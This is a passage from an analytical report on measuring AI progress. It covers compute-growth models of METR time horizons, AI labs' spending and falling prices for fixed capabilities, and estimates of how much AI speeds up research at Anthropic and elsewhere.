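**Step 3.** Suppose training and research compute keep constant shares of development compute, D. Then both grow at the rate g(D), and substituting into step 1 gives:

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(D)

**Step 4.** This is a fixed proportion only if γ stays constant. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and development compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model requires a constant γ. F must then be a power law, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

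The paper uses a λ/β of about 0.95, from an outside estimate for OpenAI. With γ at 0.454, the multiplier in step 3 is about 0.89. Ten times the development compute would raise the time horizon nearly 8-fold, while ten times the training compute with unchanged methods would raise it only 2.8-fold. Most of the difference comes from better methods developed with the extra research compute.

The most contestable assumption, made in step 2, is that neither human nor AI labor limits the search for ideas. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model would stop working if a software-only singularity began. When they add labor to the model and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold per year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This version might understate the role of labor because it counts employees but not work done by AI. How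 easily labor can replace compute is also disputed.

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues raise a problem for step 1, which assumes that a single number, A, multiplies compute equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the extreme alternative, in which better methods help only when there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, slower compute growth would still slow progress, but by limiting the size of training runs as well as the number of experiments. The model's conclusion could therefore be roughly right even if its assumption about A is wrong.

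### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute, and the lines for families built with different methods should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods.

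They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The lines flattened slightly for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, which left the bigger ones with too little data for their size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss with an ideal balance of model size and data. This raised the R-squared to 0.949.

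The paper does not treat this evidence as decisive, because it covers only two families and some flattening remained. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, at 0.972. The test also cannot distinguish the paper's theory from others in which γ is constant.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides some evidence that the slope differs between model families. On its capability index, the slope was 0.18 for the first Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The shared training text may explain part of the drop, but Ho and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

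### A forecast with slower compute growth

To see what a slowdown in compute growth would do, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's development compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information, and converted dollars into FLOP by assuming that chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

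The model then projects that AI will reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at the old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter when the slowdown starts and more of its growth has to happen at the slower pace. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

If compute has diminishing returns, one-week tasks at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and they converted spending into FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how intensively they were used.

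The projected dates look too late. Reports from November 2026 put the best models' time horizon at about a work week, at least a year ahead of even the projection without a slowdown. That counts against the old seven-month doubling trend, which both projections start from. It does not test whether slower compute growth means slower progress, because the projected slowdown has not happened yet.

Faster progress would refute the theory only if growth in compute had not sped up too. In early 2026, Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But the theory concerns development compute, which can grow even if the largest training runs stay about the same size.

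### What a count of training FLOP leaves out

Experiments use much of the development compute that doesn't go into training the model itself. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute. At that ratio, a laboratory that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP uses another 9 × 10^25 FLOP on research. A company could double its experiments and find better methods sooner without changing the FLOP count of its next model.

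Estimates of training compute often leave out reinforcement learning too. In this stage, which follows pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Mertens and colleagues, for example, calculate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text, which covers only pretraining. Companies publish little about the compute they use afterwards. When a model improves through reinforcement learning, the gain therefore looks like the result of better methods in such an estimate, even if the company used a lot of extra compute to achieve it.

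Pretraining compute can be a misleading guide to capability, as GPT-4.5 shows. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, widespread disappointment with it reinforced doubts about scaling up pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores GPT-4.5 at 2.09, below OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1, at 2.28.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so counting only the small model's training compute understates what was needed to produce it. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the performance of the larger model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train BERT, though DistilBERT could not have existed without it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore excludes models known to be distilled, but developers do not always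 disclose distillation. Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up much more than it helps the leader, who has no stronger model to copy.

Finally, a reasoning model can do better by working longer on a problem, which uses more inference compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, though it substantially raised the cost per answer. The same model's performance can therefore vary widely with how long its user lets it run, while its training FLOP, which some laws use as a threshold, stays the same.

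## How much progress does money buy?

The leading AI companies spend three to four times as much on compute each year as the year before. Meanwhile, the price of running a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score falls roughly 5- to 10-fold per year, although the newest models keep getting more expensive to run. People use "progress per dollar" to describe both what developers pay to create a capability and what users pay for one that already exists.

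### What the leading companies spend

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI puts the growth in Anthropic's spending at fourfold per year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

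Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. A competitor that learns from the leader which methods work can skip much of this exploration and may match the result for a fraction of the cost. The cost of a final run therefore understates what the leader spent and is a better guide to what a follower will spend.

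Epoch AI has also split the spending of three companies by purpose, using press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
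| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on development compute as on staff, and Z.ai two and a half times as much. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, and Anthropic's IPO prospectus has since given higher ones. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, reports 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, an operating loss of over $8 billion and $7.33 billion spent on compute and infrastructure. These figures imply total costs of around $12.6 billion, so compute's share was about 58%, not 70%.

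### Progress per development dollar

Comparing growth in compute spending with METR's trend gives a rough rate of return. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold per year, which is two doublings, and the time horizon of the best models has doubled about 2.8 times per year since 2023. Each doubling of Anthropic's spending has therefore coincided with about 1.4 doublings of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly, so its figure is 1.8. METR's trend combines record-setting models from several developers, so these figures don't measure what either company achieved with its own money.

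The return looks much worse when measured per dollar. If doubling spending from $20 billion to $40 billion per year brought the same 1.4 doublings of progress as the first doubling of spending, from $433 million, it took 46 times as much added spending.

Cheaper chips have helped only a little. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that computing performance per dollar improves by around 30% per year. If that rate applies to Anthropic, its fourfold annual growth in spending bought about 5.2 times as much compute each year, and falling prices account for only about a sixth of the doublings. With a flat budget, its compute would double only every 2.6 years or so. The invented laboratory in the first section would double its compute every year on a flat budget, because its dollar bought twice as much compute each year.

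### Why budgets are a blurred measure

A company's compute bill covers serving customers as well as research. Epoch AI estimates that inference took 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so inference's share may have risen since. If it has, development spending grew less than fourfold, and each development dollar bought more progress than the calculation above suggests. Research spending is even harder to isolate at Google, which divides its chips between its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

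Budgets also change with prices. Memory makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, so higher memory prices could raise a laboratory's spending without adding any compute. A bidding war for researchers would likewise raise the payroll without adding staff. AI labor, which could count as either compute or staff, is a fast-growing expense. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, though OpenAI's own cost is probably lower.

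Some of the spending involves no cash. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, a gap of $21 billion. The Chinese news service 财联社, in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), puts research and development at about $19 billion of the total. It also cites an insider who puts the operating loss at $8 billion without non-cash items such as stock pay and compute credits from Microsoft, which suggests non-cash costs of roughly $13 billion. Measures of progress per dollar should include these costs, because compute bought with credits trains models just as well as compute bought with cash.

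Reported losses are a poor substitute for spending because they can include large accounting charges that don't pay for chips or researchers. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about $38.5 billion, but most of the increase came from revaluing investors' stakes as the company became more valuable. In *We must pay Google the difference*, Dina (2026) reports that a $34 billion accounting charge made up most of Anthropic's $42 billion loss. Dina also reports $518 billion of compute commitments that Anthropic largely cannot cancel, a total that Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion a month later. These commitments cover future years, so dividing this year's progress by them would make no sense. A law that sets a threshold in dollars has to specify which of these totals applies.

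### The falling price of a fixed ability

Companies usually charge for model use by the token, a short piece of text. To measure how these prices change, Epoch AI took an older model's score on a benchmark as a milestone, found successively cheaper models that could match it, and fitted an exponential trend to their prices. It did this for several milestones on each of six benchmarks. Depending on the milestone, prices fell 9- to 900-fold per year.

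The price of matching GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold per year. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33% of the questions correctly. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 cost $0.12 per million tokens and answered 53% correctly.

The upper end of the range is less reliable. The steepest decline in Epoch AI's data is in the price of matching GPT-4o's performance on the same benchmark, a trend based on four models released within seven months. The lowest price fell 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the rate of about 900-fold comes from extending the fitted trend to a full year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

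Prices fall much more slowly for a buyer who always chooses the same class of model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Such a buyer benefits mostly from better models rather than lower bills.

### Falling prices and rising costs

Price per token can mislead because newer models, especially reasoning models, often use many more tokens per question. Gundlach and his co-authors, whose experiments on older and newer model designs appeared in the previous section, therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of a price-comparison site and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests.

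Their main formula is:

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

The middle term adjusts for a model's score, so c measures how fast cost changes at a given score. Gundlach and colleagues focus on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a cost-conscious buyer would choose among those.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
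|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32 |

The software result is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no decline. The other two declines are clear but far below 900-fold. Gundlach and colleagues differed from Epoch AI in counting tokens, using a later period and including many more models. Like Epoch AI, they found faster declines at higher levels of ability. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold per year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

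Prices fall partly because competition squeezes profit margins and chips get cheaper. To remove the effect of shrinking margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can download these models and sell access to them, so their prices should stay close to cost. After also adjusting for falling chip prices, the researchers attribute a price drop of about threefold per year to better methods.

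Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year. This can happen even while the price of reaching a given score falls. Suppose the best model costs $100 to run on a benchmark, and a year later other models reach the same score for $20. The new best model scores higher but needs 25 times as much computation as those cheaper models, so it costs $500 to run, five times as much as the best model a year earlier.

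Gundlach and colleagues estimated the yearly improvement on benchmarks with and without an adjustment for spending per question. On GPQA Diamond, the adjustment reduced the improvement from 1.30 to 0.68, measured in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. About half of the measured gain was therefore associated with higher spending. On the other two benchmarks, the share was 15% for mathematics and 19% for software.

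The GPQA Diamond result applies to the models that offered the best value at some level of cost. Adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven models that set record scores. This is weak evidence against the main result, since seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of cost. But it makes "half of progress came from spending" too strong a summary, especially as the method finds a correlation and cannot show what would have happened with smaller budgets.

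### What an hour of AI work costs

Unlike benchmark questions, the tasks behind METR's time horizon get longer as models improve, so a rising cost per task might be harmless if the tasks lengthen just as fast. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord proposed dividing the cost of a task at the limit of a model's time horizon by the hours a human would need for it. If this hourly cost rises, the time horizon shows what models can do at great expense but not what employers would pay for.

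Ord used a METR chart from 2025 that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the money allowed per task. Each model had a point where its cost per hour of human work was lowest, and spending more than that brought diminishing returns. At that point, xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 per hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs climbed steeply towards the end of each curve. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable growth in inference spending.

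He lists several weaknesses himself. The chart covers few models, he did not plot hourly cost against release date, and METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models, based on those of the older o1.

A more serious problem is that the chart's horizontal axis shows a spending limit, not what a typical task costs. A model's 50% horizon also depends on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. To reach a two-hour horizon, GPT-5 needs a limit high enough to complete some tasks of four hours or more, so dividing that limit by two hours overstates the hourly cost. In METR's public data on individual runs, priced at commercial token rates, the median successful GPT-5 run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a limit of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

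In the same data, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost around 3% of what a human would charge, with no upward trend across successive leading models. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. These figures somewhat understate the models' costs, because an employer also pays for failed attempts and models tend to succeed on the cheaper long tasks. But including the failures mainly raises the costs of a few early reasoning models and still produces no upward trend. On balance, the evidence is against Ord's conclusion and suggests that tasks at the frontier cost more mostly because they are longer.

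### Performance as a curve

Performance depends on spending, so METR's July 2026 overview of metrics compares an AI agent with a human using two curves, each showing the score reached for a given expenditure. The agent's curve typically rises quickly and then flattens, while the human's rises more slowly but for longer. The overview defines the "expenditure horizon" as the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a human with the same budget.

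Suppose a company wants a program to run faster. For $100, an agent makes it 10% faster, while the same money barely buys enough of an engineer's time to read the code. For $5,000, either can make it 20% faster. Beyond that, the agent makes no further progress but the engineer does, so the expenditure horizon is $5,000. If the engineer needs $2,000 to reach 10%, the agent achieves that result at one-twentieth of the cost, saving $1,900.

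The expenditure horizon stops working once an agent beats humans at every budget, because the agent and human curves no longer cross. It is also unstable when the curves are almost parallel, since a small error in either can shift the crossing point a long way. The ratio of costs at a fixed score avoids the first problem but needs a score that both the agent and humans can reach.

A new model can shift the agent's curve to the left, making known results cheaper, or raise its ceiling, allowing results that no budget could buy before. The METR overview cites evidence that recent generations of models have improved more in the range and reliability of what they can do than in efficiency. A falling price at a fixed score measures only the shift to the left.

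### Who can afford a capability, and when

Prices at fixed performance help estimate how soon an existing capability will spread. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI in 2024. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold per year, the same performance should cost $30 per task after two to three years. At the 31-fold rate for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, reaching that price would take about 16 months. A government worried about misuse could make the same calculation for a dangerous capability, using the cost of running the first model that has it and a guess at what an attacker could pay.

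The calculation can start only once a model has the capability, because until then the capability has no price. A steep fall in prices doesn't mean that the next capability is close, since competition and cheaper chips can lower the price of existing capabilities even when the best models aren't improving. Development budgets show that a company is buying more compute, sometimes years ahead, but not how many more doublings the next capability will take or how much of the money will go to serving customers.

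## How much progress does an hour of research work buy?

One METR researcher estimates that AI coding tools had made each researcher at Anthropic about two and a half times as productive by mid-2026. Estimates for other groups, made with other methods, range from a slowdown to a 13-fold speedup, partly because the methods measure different things. Progress per hour also depends on how much compute each researcher has and on whether AI systems' hours count as research.

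### Research productivity

Economists often measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of people working on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) did this for a range of technologies and found that the ratio had fallen steeply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much.

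The same calculation gives a similar result for AI. If a laboratory's staff grows 1.6-fold per year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues assumed for OpenAI, while the time horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, the growth rate per employee falls by almost 40% each year. The speedup from doubling every 196 days to doubling every 129 days would offset less than a year of hiring.

The choice of scale matters here too. Measured in hours added to the time horizon, progress per employee would rise more than fourfold each year. Bloom and colleagues used percentages because many growth theories expect steady research effort to produce steady percentage growth. Nobody has shown that percentage growth is the right way to measure progress in AI capability.

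Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, fitted a formula with both people and computers in it:

research output = A × compute^0.2 × labor^0.8

Compute here is the stock of US computing power, labor is the number of people in relevant computing jobs, and A is a constant that mostly sets the units. The exponents are based on each input's share of income rather than fitted to the data. In this kind of formula, a competitive industry pays each input a share of income equal to its exponent. US research organizations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay, which implies an exponent of about 0.8 for labor.

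The formula explains why research output grew much more slowly than computing power. Computing power doubled about every two years. With an exponent of 0.2, output doubles once for every five doublings of computing power, or once every ten years. AI papers and patents doubled at about that rate. Scores on machine learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, though, and Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing had grown. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

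The 80% share for labor looks far too high for an AI developer today. MiniMax spent three times as much on development compute as on staff, which by the same reasoning would give exponents of around 0.75 for compute and 0.25 for labor. The formula also assumes that these shares stay the same however cheap computing becomes, which is true only if each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to labor leads developers to use 1% more compute relative to labor.

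### Can people replace computers?

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory trying to minimize costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When inputs are complements, a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output.

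Take a laboratory with one unit of compute and one of labor, which together produce one unit of research effort. With equal weights, the usual formula is:

effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Now give the laboratory much more labor, for instance by running AI researchers, but no more compute for experiments.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor |
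|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

At 10 times the labor, effort differs by at most a factor of about 2.5 among the rows with some substitution. At 1,000 times the labor, effort is over 100 times as high with an elasticity of 2 as with an elasticity of 0.5, which limits effort to twice its starting level. We therefore can't learn much from small increases in labor about the effects of very large ones.

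The elasticity also affects how to interpret historical progress per hour. If compute and labor are complements, researchers with more chips get more done per hour without being any better at research, and progress per hour will fall at a laboratory that hires faster than it buys chips.

### One dataset, two elasticities

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. For each company and year, they collected headcount, average pay, the rental price of the chips it probably used, and the compute it used to train models. They assumed that AI did no research before 2025.

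Their basic equation follows from the assumption that companies get their research done as cheaply as possible:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

As computing got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that compute and labor can easily replace each other.

But raw FLOP may be the wrong thing to count. An experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a model a thousand times larger, so as models grow, useful experiments need more compute too. In their alternative version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. This adds a term to the equation:

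\+ (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and the largest training run grows to use 1,000 times as many FLOP, so a full-scale experiment costs 100 times as much. Suppose also that the company's compute bill grows faster than its payroll. If the input is FLOP, the company spent a bigger share of its budget on compute as compute got cheaper, as it would if compute could replace staff. If the input is experiments, the company spent a bigger share on them even though they had become much more expensive, which suggests that it couldn't do without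 experiments.

The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimates as long as it stayed constant. But the assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the experiments estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the longer equation, so that version's excellent fit (an R-squared of 0.98) is weak evidence for it.

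The basic version is also doubtful, because adding training compute to the equation made the elasticity fall sharply. If that version were correct, the elasticity should have stayed the same. Both versions use only 27 observations, and their headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers. The two estimates are best read as a reason to distrust any forecast that depends on a single elasticity, including forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research.

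### What is a researcher-hour when AI does research?

Once AI does part of the research, there are at least four ways to count labor, and productivity can be rising by one count but not by another.

Human hours are the simplest measure of research work. They show how much progress accompanies each hour of employees' time, but leave out the AI's work. To account for that work, a laboratory can multiply human hours by labor uplift. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines an uplift of four to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour without burning out.

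Another option is to convert the AI's work into researcher-equivalents by estimating how long people would have taken to do it. A fourth option is to measure the share of all research work that AI does.

In a hypothetical laboratory, staff work 100,000 hours a year. In year 1 they have no AI help, and the laboratory's capability index rises by 10 points. In year 2 they have AI with an uplift of 2.5, and the index rises by 20 points. The AI completes tasks that would have taken people 400,000 hours.

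| Way of counting | Work in year 2 | Points per 100,000 hours | Change from year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 100,000 hours | 20 | doubles |
| Human hours times uplift | 250,000 hours | 8 | falls by a fifth |
| Human hours plus AI researcher-equivalents | 500,000 hours | 4 | falls by three fifths |
| Share of work done by AI | 80% | | |

The AI's 400,000 hours add only 150,000 hours' worth of useful labor because much of what it does is work nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the engineer in charge thought a human would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but without AI, Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

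Another weakness of researcher-equivalents is that a thousand extra workers are not the same as one team working a thousand times faster. Some steps have to wait for others, and many workers will try the same ideas. The growth model in the first section allows for this with the exponent λ, which is below 1 when some of the added effort is wasted.

The AI's own working hours are no better as a unit. Anthropic describes an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible result. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of compute. If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the researchers closed 0.29 percentage points of the gap per hour worked, and the agents closed 0.12 per hour of running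 time. Per human hour, the agents' result looks far better, because people did little beyond choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. However, the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of the company's own research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These details come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

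"Led" (AL4) is the second-highest level on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At this level, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. No task had reached AL5, and over 90% of the work was at the level of human-AI collaboration or higher.

To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and Slack messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. So a Claude model graded Claude's own contribution, and an error in how it applies the scale could affect every category.

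This share depends on how many tasks reach AL4, so a 26-fold rise doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to that level at once, and later improvements of the same size might move far fewer.

The share is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time and now take none, while all other work stays the same. Research would go 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining 74%. The real effect could be larger, since AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, since supervision takes time. A more basic objection, raised in a comment on Redwood Research's blog, is that AI changes which work a company does, so the share isn't measured against a fixed total. If Claude takes on thousands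 of small new chores, its share will rise even if staff do the same research as before.

### Trials with software developers

A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took about 20% longer on average when AI was allowed, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

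The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, and some of the developers had little practice with them. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured matters more now than the slowdown itself, because much of the current evidence comes from surveys and interviews.

METR had trouble repeating the trial with newer tools because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In a February update, METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of them had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so METR considers its new estimate a likely lower bound on the benefit. The most enthusiastic AI users may also have declined to take part in the study. As models improve, this kind of trial will miss more of the benefit.

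METR has tried a cheaper substitute that uses logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a February analysis of 5,305 sessions by seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR's *Notes* describe the method as a way to find an upper bound. The method counts the full human time for every task as replaced by AI, including tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

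### Surveys of staff

In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) asked how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. The trial found a slowdown in roughly the period the 1.3 estimate covers, but it studied different people doing different work. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, possibly because they knew about the trial.

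Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure when the company polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

It's also unclear what they took "four times as much" to mean. A respondent could have meant the speed of typical coding tasks, everything they produced, or the value of their research. Only the last is labor uplift in Redwood Research's sense. METR has criticized Anthropic for relying on a different staff survey in an earlier risk report. In its May review, METR (2026) judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated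 answers to such questions.

### Eight times as much code

Counting finished work doesn't rely on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

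In a July note published by METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa works out what the figure could imply. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. He starts from the fact that writing code is only part of research. If it used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI speeds up nothing else, the simplest economic model gives:

uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

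This model assumes an elasticity of 1 between code and other research work, such as planning and interpreting experiments. Other values barely change the result. At an elasticity of 0.5, people quickly run out of uses for more code and move to other tasks. They would spend only 17% of their time coding, so they would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the uplift would be 2.75. At an elasticity of 3, code can replace most other work. People would spend 95% of their time coding, so they would have to code only 4.2 times as fast to produce the same amount, and the uplift would be 3.07.

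Kwa then considers that AI may help less with the code that matters most, which under his assumptions lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Ten developers in the 2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1.

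Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Within two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, though the newer models did not seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. His calculation also leaves out AI's help with tasks other than coding. If AI made those tasks 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. He settles on an estimate of about 2.5.

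The weakest assumption is that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. If they write extra tools because doing so has become easy and fun, the amount of code rises without a matching gain in research. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the links between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check.

A high uplift for researchers can produce a much smaller speedup of research as a whole. With the exponent of about 0.55 from the first section, an uplift of 2.8 makes research and development about 1.8 times as fast if compute stays the same. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

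### Why the methods disagree

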